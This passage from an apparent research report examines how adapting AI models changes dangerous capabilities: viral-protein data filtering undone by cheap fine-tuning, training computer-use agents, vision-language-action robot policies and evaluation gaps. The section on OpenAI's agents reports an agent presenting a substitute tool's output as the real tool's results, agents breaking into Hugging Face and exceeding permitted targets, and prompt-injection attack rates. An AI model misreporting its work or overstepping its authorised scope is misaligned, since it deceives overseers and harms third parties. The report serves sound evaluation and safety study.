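The first figure is approximate because the two scores come from slightly different sets of mutations. The second uses Llama-3.1-8B, a text model with the same number of layers and width as Evo 2, as the baseline because Wei and colleagues had no untrained network. Their probe scored about 0.104 on Llama, so it could reach roughly two-thirds of its Evo 2 score without a genome model. This weakens the claim that Evo 2 had already learned the excluded material. The third figure is near zero because ESM-2, a public protein model whose developers did not exclude viruses, scored about the same without adaptation. Adapting ESM-2 might have put it ahead.

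Even the strongest of these correlations is weak, and Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2's current abilities are not easy to exploit for harm. Their result still matters for adapted models because BioReason's projector, like the probe, is a linear layer that takes Evo 2's hidden features as input. A low score for Evo 2's own predictions is therefore poor evidence about what an attached language model could use.

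Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), several of them from AISI, ran a better-controlled experiment in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of the ESM-2 design from scratch, with 8 million to 3 billion weights, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. At the largest size, excluding viral proteins lowered the rank correlation for viral mutations by 0.124 and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was larger in bigger models. But most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none.

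Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored nearly all the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even for the largest model. The filtered models had mostly lacked the ability and learned it from the new data. Computing costs rose with model size. These costs exclude the work of finding suitable data, though for proteins most such data is public. The tests measure skill with viral proteins in general, and no benchmark yet converts such scores into a risk of harm.

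Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning carried over well between closely related viruses but poorly between more distant ones. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a viral family to predict its proteins well. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data, or to the models themselves, because excluding data from training is not enough on its own once the weights are public.

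## Training a model to operate a computer

A vision-language model already has most of the parts it needs to use a computer. It can read a screenshot and write a line of text such as click(812, 344), which a small program can turn into a mouse click. Engineers can therefore adapt the model by retraining its weights, improving the program around it, or both, without adding a new kind of output.

### From text to mouse clicks

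*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a full recipe for turning open vision-language models into computer-use agents, along with the data and code. The agents can take about a dozen kinds of action, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing a key combination, waiting, and ending the task by declaring success or failure.

The agent works in a loop. Suppose the instruction I is to insert a table into a slide. The program takes a screenshot s₀, and the model writes some reasoning followed by an action a₀. The program carries out the action and takes a new screenshot s₁, and the model writes its next action. At step i, the model assigns each possible action the probability

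P(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ)

Keeping every screenshot would make the input very long, so Wang and colleagues normally give the model three, along with a short written record of its earlier actions. Some agents have tools besides the mouse and keyboard. The agent in *SCALECUA* (2026) can also write files and submit answers in one of its two test environments, and these tool calls are text too.

The usual benchmark for computer use is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on real desktop software. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains how it works. Each task has an instruction, a virtual computer saved in a fixed starting state, and a script that checks the computer's state at the end. The agent can reach the correct state by any route within a limited number of steps. OSWorld's developers later repaired faulty tasks and released the result as OSWorld-Verified.

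### Learning from recordings and from success

Wang and colleagues collected recordings of people doing 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each. A single task can produce thousands of mouse movements and key presses, so their software merges these into a few meaningful actions. It then pairs each action with an image of the screen just before it. For a click, it uses a frame from before the mouse started moving, because otherwise the cursor might already be on the right button and the model would learn to click wherever the cursor was.

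Training on these pairs alone reached only 4.4 percent on OSWorld. Wang and colleagues then had another company's model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write out the reasoning behind each action. Claude also marked the steps where the person had made a mistake, so that the agent could learn to notice and correct mistakes rather than copy them. Training on about 27,000 recordings with this reasoning added brought the open model Qwen2-VL to 18.5 percent. Much of the improvement therefore depended on text from a stronger model, and the adaptation budget should include access to one.

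Human recordings are expensive, but online videos of people working at computers can substitute for them. In *Watch and Learn* (2025), an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that leads from one observation to the next, labels such videos with the missing clicks and key presses. This produced 53,000 training examples.

After training on recordings, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and a checking script decides whether it succeeded. The agent in *UltraCUA* (2025) went through its recorded examples three times and then had 150 steps of reinforcement learning. *SCALECUA* uses a method called GRPO. The agent tries the same task several times, and each attempt i gets a credit of

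Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the task. If two out of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a credit of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, there is no difference between them to learn from.

Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally. Even a rare success in an evaluation can mean that a developer has successful attempts to train on. One of the smaller OpenCUA agents completed 18.4 percent of OSWorld tasks when given a single attempt at each, and 39.2 percent at least once in sixteen attempts.

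### Scores before and after training

This table gives success rates on OSWorld-Verified, in percent, with a limit of 100 steps. Most figures come from Wang and colleagues. Kimi-VL-A3B's score after training comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results.

| Base model | Before | After | Training data, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 10.3 | 17.7 | 20 billion |
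| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.9 | 34.8 | about 100 billion |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.0 | 45.0 | 266 billion |

Kimi-VL-A3B had the highest score of the three models before training and the lowest afterwards. It is smaller and got much less training, so this is not a fair comparison. But an evaluator who ranked the models by their scores as released would have wrongly predicted their order after training.

The 40-point gain for the largest model probably overstates the gain from adaptation, C(M, b) − C(M, 0), because the 5.0 percent came from a run with no special program around the model.

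The base models were also better at individual steps than their scores on whole tasks suggest. Wang and colleagues tested whether models could choose an acceptable next action at each point in 100 recorded tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did so 64.8 percent of the time, and its trained version 79.1 percent. At those rates, they would complete about 1 percent and 10 percent of ten-step tasks if every step had to be right. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so this calculation is rough, but it shows how a moderate improvement in single steps can look like a sudden new ability. The recorded tasks came from the same collection as the training data, which favoured the trained model, so the base model's real disadvantage on single steps may be even smaller.

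None of this separates the effect of pretraining from that of the added data, which would require a control model trained from random initialisation. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) offers a hint. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B partly on data from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the model's score on a set of Windows tasks rose from 14.9 to 36.0 percent. That beat Claude's own score of 32.6 percent, but only by about five tasks out of 141.

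The gains may also be narrow. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested agents on a different set of software tasks. The small open agent GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, which had a reported score of 52.3 percent on OSWorld, scored 5.7 percent on the new tasks, and EvoCUA-8B fell from 46.1 to 10.9 percent. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3 percent of the new tasks, so they are not simply much harder. The small agents seem to have learned more about OSWorld's kind of task than about computers in general. This is only partly reassuring about misuse, since an attacker may need an agent to work on just one kind of software and can train it for that.

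### Gains from the surrounding program

Engineers can also improve an agent without training the main model. A more elaborate scaffold, or framework, might split a job into parts, check the results or hand some of the work to another model. The leaderboard data from Yutori include OpenAI's o3 alone and inside several frameworks, again with 100 steps:

| Setup | Success rate, percent |
|---|---|
| o3 alone | 23.0 |
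| o3 with Jedi-7B | 51.0 |
| o3 in GTA1 | 53.1 |
| o3 in Agent S2.5 | 56.0 |

The weights of o3 are the same in every row. When o3 is paired with Jedi-7B, o3 decides what to do, and Jedi-7B, a second model trained for the purpose, works out where on the screen to click. So some of the 28-point improvement comes from Jedi-7B's weights rather than from ordinary programming.

Allowing more steps also helps. On its own, o3 scored 9.1 percent with 15 steps and 23.0 percent with 100. Trying a task several times and choosing the best attempt raised the score of Agent S3, a framework using GPT-5, from 62.6 to 69.9 percent.

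*Watch and Learn* comes closer to comparing prompting with fine-tuning because it uses the same video data for both. Adding the data as worked examples in the prompt improved the o3 and Jedi framework by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning a small open agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on the data improved it by 5.9 points, from 18.1 to 24.0. The two systems started from different levels, so this doesn't prove that training is the better use of the data.

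Over a longer period, changes in the weights have made a very large difference. With no framework and the same limit of 100 steps, scores for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models rose from 35.6 percent for version 3.7 to 41.4 for version 4, 62.9 for 4.5 and 72.1 for 4.6. These gains come from both better pretraining and more training on computer use, and the leaderboard doesn't show how much each contributed. A framework called Pointer, which can also run code, raised Sonnet 4.6's score to 81.5 percent. That gain is smaller than o3's, although a model that starts at 72 percent has less room to improve.

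### Scores in 2026

By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0 percent on OSWorld-Verified without a framework, and the best framework had scored 90.2 percent. The human reference score is 72.4 percent, which GPT-5.4 had already passed with 75 percent, according to heise online's *GPT-5.4*. Holo3-35B-A3B, a much smaller specialised model, scored 80.4 percent. Its developer, H Company, writes in *Introducing Holo4* that it trained Holo3 on human-written and computer-generated instructions across a wide range of interfaces.

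OSWorld no longer distinguishes well between the best agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces its mostly short tasks with 108 long ones, in which an agent may have to combine several sources or handle requirements that change halfway through. In June 2026, the best agent tested, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 percent of them and scored 54.8 percent with partial credit. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 72.6 percent for the model of the same name, which Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, lists as a partial-credit score on a subset of the tasks. Steel.dev also lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9 percent with partial credit and 41.7 percent without. Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading for that run, so the scores are not directly comparable. Even so, agents have clearly improved quickly on long tasks too, though they still leave many unfinished.

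### How OpenAI evaluated its agents

OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025 as a research preview. It used a version of GPT-4o that could view web pages in its own browser, click and type. In May, OpenAI moved Operator to a version of o3 and explained the change in an addendum to o3's system card, the document where a developer reports its safety tests.

In that addendum, OpenAI (2025) gave the Operator version the same risk ratings as o3, below the company's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI argued that it had added little training and that Operator had no built-in terminal for typing commands or running code. It reran biology tests, on which the new version did worse than o3, but reported no new capability results for cybersecurity or self-improvement. Some websites offer a command line in an ordinary browser window, which weakens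 the argument about the missing terminal.

Most of the new tests concerned the actions Operator would take on a computer. It refused every request in OpenAI's test of illegal activities, and asked for confirmation before 94 percent of the important actions that required it. Another test used prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to take control of the agent. These attacks succeeded 20 percent of the time without a separate monitor to catch them, compared with 23 percent for the earlier version.

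Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal and access to users' files. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports new tests in all three risk areas. This time OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's earlier models had been close to the threshold, and the agent was slightly more capable. OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could cross the threshold even if none looked important alone.

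The improvement was greatest where the agent could use its new tools. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. On hard virology questions that depended less on searching, it did no better than o3. When the agent failed to install a protein design tool, it wrote a substitute and presented the output as the real tool's results. Experts who tried the agent rated it lower on tasks that required action than on knowledge questions, perhaps because of technical faults.

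In cybersecurity and self-improvement, the agent performed about as well as o3 and stayed below High. But in the cybersecurity tests, the agent typed commands on a computer without a graphical display, and web browsing was switched off in the reported comparisons because the agent could otherwise have looked up solutions. These tests therefore did not show whether clicking through real websites made the agent more useful to a hacker. OpenAI described its results as a lower bound on what the system could do.

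A problem with the product also affected the tests. While SecureBio was running two sets of questions, the agent stopped doing long searches and began answering after about fifteen seconds of reasoning. It then scored below o3. An evaluator who missed the change might have concluded that adding tools had made the model worse.

The new rating triggered additional safeguards, including monitors that check all the agent's traffic for dangerous biology. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that this was the first time OpenAI's safety case depended on safeguards and not just on a lack of dangerous ability. Some other safeguards had weakened. ChatGPT agent refused 89 percent of requests for high-stakes financial actions such as account transfers, compared with 98 percent for Operator on o3.

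By 2026, OpenAI was building computer use into its main models. *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes GPT-5.4 as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with the ability built in. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes it as also the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. In April, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covered confirmations during computer use and accidental destruction of data alongside the ordinary safety tests. A June 2026 system card from Anthropic has adjacent sections on malicious computer use and malicious use of its coding agent.

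Later tests also check whether an agent keeps to its assignment. After its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gives an agent a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

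### When a customer makes the conversion

Developers test this adaptation better than most others because they do it themselves. They want to sell computer-use agents, so they have a finished agent to test before release. Now that computer use is part of the main model, testing the released model covers much more of what customers will do with it.

When a customer trains a model to operate a computer, the result isn't automatically tested for dangerous capabilities. If Alibaba had tested the computer use of its model Qwen2.5-VL-72B before release, a score of 5 percent would have looked like good evidence that the model couldn't operate a computer. Wang and colleagues later trained it to score 45 percent. Their largest training run used 480 specialised processors, which few amateurs could afford, but one of their smaller runs used 96 for about ten hours. They also released their recordings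 and code, so other teams can skip much of the work.

Customers of a closed model have less control over its weights, but they may not need that control. The frameworks around o3 more than doubled its score without changing the model. Because the model outputs a click as text, customers could also, in principle, train a new agent through a fine-tuning service that accepts screenshots. The company would have to repeat its capability tests on the new agent to know how the training had changed its capabilities.

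Open-weight developers can convert a model themselves before release, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss in agent environments to estimate its worst-case risks. Converting a model for computer use is now fairly ordinary engineering, with public data and a benchmark to check whether the conversion worked. A company that sells language models has much less reason to build and test a robot.

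## Adding an action head to a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) can find a cup in a camera image and explain how to pick it up, but it has no output that a motor can use. Adding one produces a vision-language-action model (VLA). The three main designs differ in how much new network they put between the VLM and the motors.

### From words to motor commands

The earliest VLAs needed no new network because they wrote motor commands as text. Google DeepMind's RT-2 introduced this design in 2023, and *VLANeXt Family* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a small version as the starting point for its experiments. An action is a short list of numbers, typically three for moving the gripper, three for turning it and one for opening or closing it. The engineer scales each number to between −1 and 1 and splits that range into 256 equal bins, so 0.3 falls in bin 166, counting from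 zero. Each bin replaces one rarely used token in the model's vocabulary. The model learns to write the tokens for the action that a demonstrator took, and a small program turns them back into numbers.

Another design reads the whole action from one extra token. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, write it as

action = MLP(VLM([img … img, text … text, ActionQuery]))

Here img and text are the vectors for the camera image and the instruction. ActionQuery is a learned vector at the end of the input, which gathers information from the image and the instruction as it passes through the VLM's layers. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of a few layers that turns the query's final vector into the next four or ten actions, depending on the simulator. It has roughly 7 to 14 million weights, less than 1 percent as many as the VLM. Training minimises

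L = (1/|B|) Σ ( ‖a_pos − â_pos‖² + BCE(a_end, â_end) )

where the sum runs over a batch B of examples. The first term compares the predicted movement, a_pos, with the demonstrator's movement, â_pos. In practice, the team used a variant called the Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors, so a few odd demonstrations do less damage. The second term, binary cross-entropy, is about whether the gripper should be open or closed, and it is small when the policy gives the demonstrator's choice a high probability.

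Minimising a squared error pushes a policy towards the average of its examples. If half the demonstrators go left around a bowl and half go right, the average runs into the bowl. A flow-matching action expert can avoid this. Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Actions*, follow π0, a VLA from 2024, in attaching a second network with dozens of layers, each of which reads the intermediate results of one of the VLM's layers. In training, they mix a demonstrated run of actions a with random noise ε:

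a_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τa

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. The expert receives the mixture, τ and the VLM's intermediate results, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. In operation, it starts from fresh noise and takes ten small steps in the directions it predicts to produce a sequence of 30 actions. Depending on the starting noise, the actions can follow the left-hand route or the right-hand one. The ten steps slow the system down, taking 163 milliseconds on one consumer graphics card, about twice as long as the VLM's single pass.

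A poor choice of action head can make a capable VLM look weak. Wu and colleagues tried several heads on the same language model and vision encoder, using the Spatial tasks from LIBERO, a simulator benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects around a table. The text-token version succeeded in 19.8 percent of attempts and a version with a two-layer head in 30.2 percent. Enlarging the head to twelve layers raised this to 64.4 percent, and predicting eight actions at a time raised it to 74.6 percent. The training runs were short and used no other robot data. OpenVLA, a text-token model that had already trained on a large robot collection, scores 84.7 percent on the same tasks, so the text-token design can work with more robot training.

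### Does a better VLM make a better robot?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and Alibaba's Qwen team, used the small-head design to compare 24 VLMs, nine of them public models and the rest further-trained variants of these. Every policy received a single camera image and the instruction, but no information about the robot's joints. Training settings were the same for all policies within each simulator.

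For Calvin, the policies were trained in three simulated scenes and tested in a fourth on 1,000 sequences of five tasks. The score is the average number of tasks completed per sequence. For SimplerEnv, they were trained on recordings of a real robot and tested in simulation, with 24 attempts at each of four tasks. The third test was LIBERO's Long set, with 50 attempts at each of ten tasks that take many steps.

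| Base VLM | Weights, billions | Calvin, out of 5 | SimplerEnv, percent | LIBERO-Long, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.8 | 3.86 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.4 | 3.94 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
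| PaliGemma-2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |

Kosmos-2, a 2023 model and the smallest of the nine, came last on Calvin, first on SimplerEnv and second on LIBERO-Long. The largest model came last on SimplerEnv. The correlation between the VLMs' scores on general tests of image understanding and the robot scores was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO-Long, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation.

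These correlations are rough. With only 96 attempts per model on SimplerEnv, chance can move a score by about ten points either way, and most of the scores in that column lie within such a range. This noise weakens any real correlation. The general scores also came from different sets of tests, and the team marked down PaliGemma and Kosmos-2 approximately to allow for this. Even the strong result on Calvin may mostly reflect a gap between the Qwen models and the other three, since the smallest Qwen model had the highest score.

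An evaluator could not have ruled out robot skill from Kosmos-2's modest general ability. A low score on ordinary VLM tests is therefore a poor basis for arguing that a robot built from the model would be incapable. The same results count against the opposite worry, that a stronger VLM automatically makes a more capable robot.

Wu and colleagues disagree on that last point. In their experiments, success on LIBERO's Spatial tasks rose from 69.8 percent with PaliGemma to 90.0 with Qwen3-VL-2B and 95.8 with Qwen3-VL-4B. They suggest that their larger head could make use of a stronger VLM, while the small head limited it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried π0's larger action expert with PaliGemma-1, and it scored 3.51 on Calvin, the same as with the small head. But PaliGemma-1 is one of the weaker models, so this doesn't show what a large head would do for a strong one. On real robots, *GigaBrain-0.7*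 (2026) found no consistent benefit from larger backbones. Gemma 4 did well on structured tasks, but only PaliGemma2 ever folded a shirt. A stronger VLM probably helps with some heads and some tasks, but nobody can yet predict which ones from the VLM's own scores.

### Pretraining matters, but extra lessons may not

Switching between the nine public VLMs often changed the scores little, but removing pretraining lowered them greatly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues retrained three of the models from random weights, and the Calvin scores fell by 2.3 to 2.5 tasks out of five and the SimplerEnv scores by 29 to 41 percentage points. The part of the score due to pretraining, C(M, b) − C(U, b) in the notation used earlier, was therefore large. The random networks used the settings chosen for the pretrained ones, which may have exaggerated the gap.

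A later experiment supports the finding. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the pretrained Qwen3-VL-4B and a randomly initialized network of the same design on three simulated benchmarks, using both a small action head and a larger diffusion-based one. The pretrained model scored 22 to 29 points higher in all six comparisons.

If general pretraining helps, further lessons in robot-related skills might be expected to help more. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested seven kinds of extra training on Qwen2.5-VL before turning it into a policy:

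- pointing to a named place in an image
- judging sizes and distances in rooms
- answering questions about the positions of objects on a table
- answering questions about recorded robot movements
- a broad robot-planning course, which another team had already given the model
- generating images, depth maps and outlines of objects
- a mixture of spatial and general questions

The extra training improved pointing by about 20 percent and answers about robot movements by 60 percent. But all seven resulting policies did slightly worse on Calvin than the policy from the original model, completing an average of 0.01 to 0.18 fewer tasks out of five.

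Lin and colleagues found that the effect depends on the benchmark. With the small head, every kind of extra lesson they tried improved results on LIBERO's long tasks, by up to 4 points, but worsened them on SimplerEnv, by up to 8. Learning to locate named objects helped most reliably. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) hints at why. On a benchmark where a policy started with a 19 percent success rate, training it to write out the goal of a task before acting lowered that rate by 1.2 points, while training it to describe the arm's next movement raised it by 4.1. A model may understand a task well and still lack the detailed link between what it sees and how the arm should move.

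### Which weights have to change

In their main experiments, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained every weight in the VLM along with the new head. To see whether this was necessary, they froze one part at a time. These are the Calvin scores, out of 5:

| Base VLM | All weights trained | Word embeddings frozen | Vision encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.86 | 3.85 | 2.86 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.06 | 3.87 | 2.82 |
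| PaliGemma-1 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 0.50 |

Freezing the word embeddings made little difference. Freezing the vision encoder lowered performance by one to three tasks out of five on Calvin and by at least 21 points on SimplerEnv. The 7-billion-parameter model with a frozen encoder had twice as many trainable weights as the whole 3-billion-parameter model but did much worse, so the number of trainable weights cannot explain the loss.

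One possible explanation is that the encoder, trained on photographs, had to adapt to simulated images. To test this, the team trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot actions from real camera images, then built a policy from it with the vision encoder frozen. On SimplerEnv, the policy scored 45.7 percent if the encoder had been updated during the earlier training, 28.0 percent if only the language model had been, and 27.6 percent without that training. Since the encoder improved without any simulated images, it must have learned something about control from the real ones. The visual features a VLM uses to name objects apparently lack some of the detail a robot needs to grasp them.

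This experiment did not freeze the whole VLM, but others have, with very different results. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) compares three designs with frozen backbones. OpenVLA-OFT, which uses a small head, scored 0.0 percent, SmolVLA scored 77.0, and VLA-Adapter's own design scored 86.4. Fan and colleagues trained a large action expert on a broad collection of robot recordings and then on LIBERO. With the VLM frozen, average success was 79.5 percent for Qwen3-VL-2B, 84.5 for Gemma-3-4B and 90.9 for their own model. Training the VLM as well raised these to 90.8, 91.0 and 95.3. Their model has no separate vision encoder. With its backbone frozen, it did best when the expert read its early layers, where fine visual detail is easier to find.

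So a small head alone is not enough to produce the ability, but a large head trained on plenty of robot data can recover most of it from an unchanged VLM. It is less clear how much of that success comes from the VLM. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), a policy with a frozen pretrained vision encoder scored 77.2 percent on LIBERO, no better than the 78.1 percent from an encoder trained from random weights with the rest of the policy. Pretraining helped only when the pretrained encoder was also trained further, which raised the score to 97.0 percent.

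Attaching a small head to a frozen VLM is the test that takes the least compute, but it could give a score near zero for a model that controls a robot well after full training. Full training doesn't take much compute by the standards of the field. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used eight A100 processors for every model except the largest, which took 32, and the robot recordings they used were public. If the weights are open, the need to retrain the VLM would therefore hardly stop a competent team.

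### What the robot inherits

Success rates on ordinary robot tasks combine two abilities, identifying what the instruction refers to and moving the arm correctly. *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2025) introduces a test called GrinningFace to separate them. A simulated arm has to pick up a cube and place it on whichever of three cards shows a named emoji. Emojis are common in the internet data used to train VLMs, but they almost never appear in robot recordings. The VLM in this study could identify about 90 percent of the emojis used. If the finished policy fails to recognise them, it has lost access to knowledge the VLM had.

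The team assumed that

overall success = execution success × recognition success

Execution succeeds if the cube lands on any card. Recognition is the share of these successful attempts in which the cube lands on the correct card, and guessing would give one-third. The policies trained on 500 demonstrations with 100 emojis, and the crucial test used 100 different emojis.

A standard policy, first trained on 913,000 robot recordings, learned a simple pick-and-place movement within 2,000 to 5,000 further training steps but was poor at recognising new emojis. Policies trained with LoRA on the emoji task directly from the original VLM recognised more than 90 percent of the new emojis but took 20,000 steps to learn the movement. Large-scale robot training had made the model quicker to learn movements but less able to use the original VLM's visual knowledge.

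A real robot with a simpler task, touching the named card, showed the same pattern over 30 attempts per method:

| Training method | Touched any card | Chose the right card |
|---|---|---|
| Standard robot training | 30 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Original VLM, without large-scale robot training | 28 of 30 | 20 of 28 |
| Robot training that divides actions into bins | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Robot training with latent actions | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
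| Robot training mixed with emoji naming | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Latent actions are compact codes for what changes between two video frames, which the model learned to predict alongside the motor commands. These codes give the model a more general target than exact joint movements. The best result came from mixing in training on naming emojis laid out on a table, which is very close to the skill being tested. Training with the original emoji images, away from the table, did not help, so the 26 correct choices don't show that the model's knowledge survived unaided.

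The two scores are more useful to an evaluator than their product. The standard policy moved perfectly but chose almost at random, and an evaluator who saw only its low overall success could conclude that it moved poorly. A modest change in training more than doubled its correct choices.

### What the VLM forgets

Models trained on robot actions can lose much more than emoji recognition. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B on robot recordings alone and retested it on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture. Its score fell from 88.87 to 0.04 percent. Guessing would give about 50, so the model must have stopped producing usable answers, and the score shows little about whether it could still recognise the objects. *PriorVLA* (2026) reports unreadable replies to simple visual questions after full fine-tuning. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes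 a case of "spurious forgetting", in which action training overwrote the links between images and words until the model could not describe the scene it was handling.

One of several remedies developers have tried is co-training, which mixes ordinary questions about images into the robot data. Fan and colleagues compared it with training on actions alone. The action-only model could no longer write valid text, while the co-trained model either improved or stayed within about 1.5 points of its original scores on five tests of image understanding. The co-trained model also succeeded in 69.4 percent of simulated tasks with randomised surroundings, compared with 10.7 percent for the action-only model. But *TwinBrainVLA* reports that an equal mixture of the two kinds of data failed to prevent the loss. The studies used different models, data and training schedules, and neither explains why the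 results differ.

Another remedy, knowledge insulation, stops the action expert's training errors from changing the VLM's weights. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a review, reports that this made training faster and the policy better at new situations, but that the overall evidence on whether web knowledge survives is limited. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) instead merges the weights of the finished policy with those of the original VLM, which requires no further training.

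Forgetting offers little protection against misuse, because someone who wants both the VLM's knowledge and the ability to move can use one of these remedies, or keep an unmodified copy of the VLM to plan the task and pass instructions to the policy.

The weights themselves give a different picture from the text scores. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter Redundancy in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared two VLAs with the VLMs they came from, measuring the change in each group of weights as

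ΔW_rel = ‖W_VLA − W_VLM‖ / ‖W_VLM‖

In OpenVLA's language model, the first layer and the last eight changed most. In π0.5, a successor to π0, the middle layers changed most. The team then deleted groups of weights without retraining, including attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. OpenVLA normally succeeded in 84.7 percent of LIBERO's Spatial tasks. Deleting the most-changed eighth of its language model's attention heads left the score at 84.3 percent, but deleting the least-changed eighth reduced it to zero. π0.5 showed a similar contrast. In one of OpenVLA's two vision encoders, the result was reversed, and the policy failed without the most-changed heads.

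So a robot that can no longer answer a question may still depend heavily on what its language model learned from text and images. However, the measure divides the change in the weights by their original size, so large weights can seem to have changed little, and deleting large weights damages almost any network. Units can also be essential to a finished policy without being hard to replace. After losing 80 percent of another set of units in its language model, OpenVLA scored zero, but LoRA training brought it back to at least 76 percent.

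### How well the benchmarks measure robot skill

Most of these results come from simulators, where policies can do well by learning the specifics of the test. Each LIBERO task comes with 50 demonstrations and a fixed set of starting positions, and *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) raises the question of how often a policy could succeed just by retrieving the nearest demonstration. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports that two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5, both succeeded from about 98 percent of the standard starting positions in LIBERO's Object tasks. When the objects were placed elsewhere, in positions another policy could usually handle, X-VLA succeeded 22.1 percent of the time and π0.5 89.5 percent.

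Changing the task itself is harder still. Fan and colleagues report that, on a modified version of LIBERO, π0.5 succeeded 96.0 percent of the time with altered objects and 0.8 percent with altered goals. Such policies learn by imitating demonstrations, which are overwhelmingly of harmless chores. A policy that has learned to put bowls on plates may be useless for a dangerous task until someone records demonstrations of that task or a similar one.

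Tests on real robots offer some evidence that the skills are not confined to simulators. Fan and colleagues gave three VLAs 50 demonstrations of each of three tasks, such as standing a can upright inside a roll of tape, and then 20 attempts at each. Their own model succeeded in 42 of its 60 attempts, π0.5 in 37 and StarVLA in 3. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used no physical robots, and all but one of their base models had fewer than 10 billion weights. Their finding that size and general ability matter little may not hold for the much larger VLMs that leading companies now sell.

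## Turning a video generator into a robot policy or a simulator

Vision-language models learn mostly from text and still images, which contain little about how things move. A video generator almost has to learn about motion, because a video in which a cup passes through a hand looks wrong. Several teams have therefore built robot policies from video generators instead of vision-language models. Such a policy is called a world action model (WAM) if it predicts future video and actions together.

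### Why predicting video may teach control

Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, compare two tasks for a VLA. It can move a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because its VLM learned from the web what she looks like and its robot data covered moving objects. It fails to untie a shoelace if the robot data did not include that skill. DreamZero, the policy that the team built at the chip company NVIDIA, splits such a task into two predictions:

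p(v, a | h, c, q) = p(v | h, c, q) · p(a | h, v, q)

Here h is what the cameras have recorded so far, c is the instruction, q is the current position of the robot's joints, v is the video of the next moments, and a is the motor commands for the same period. The factor p(v | h, c, q) is video prediction, the distribution over what the cameras will record as the robot unties the lace. The factor p(a | h, v, q) is inverse dynamics, the distribution over the commands that would produce that video. If the gripper in the video moves five centimetres to the left and closes, the commands have to make the real gripper do the same.

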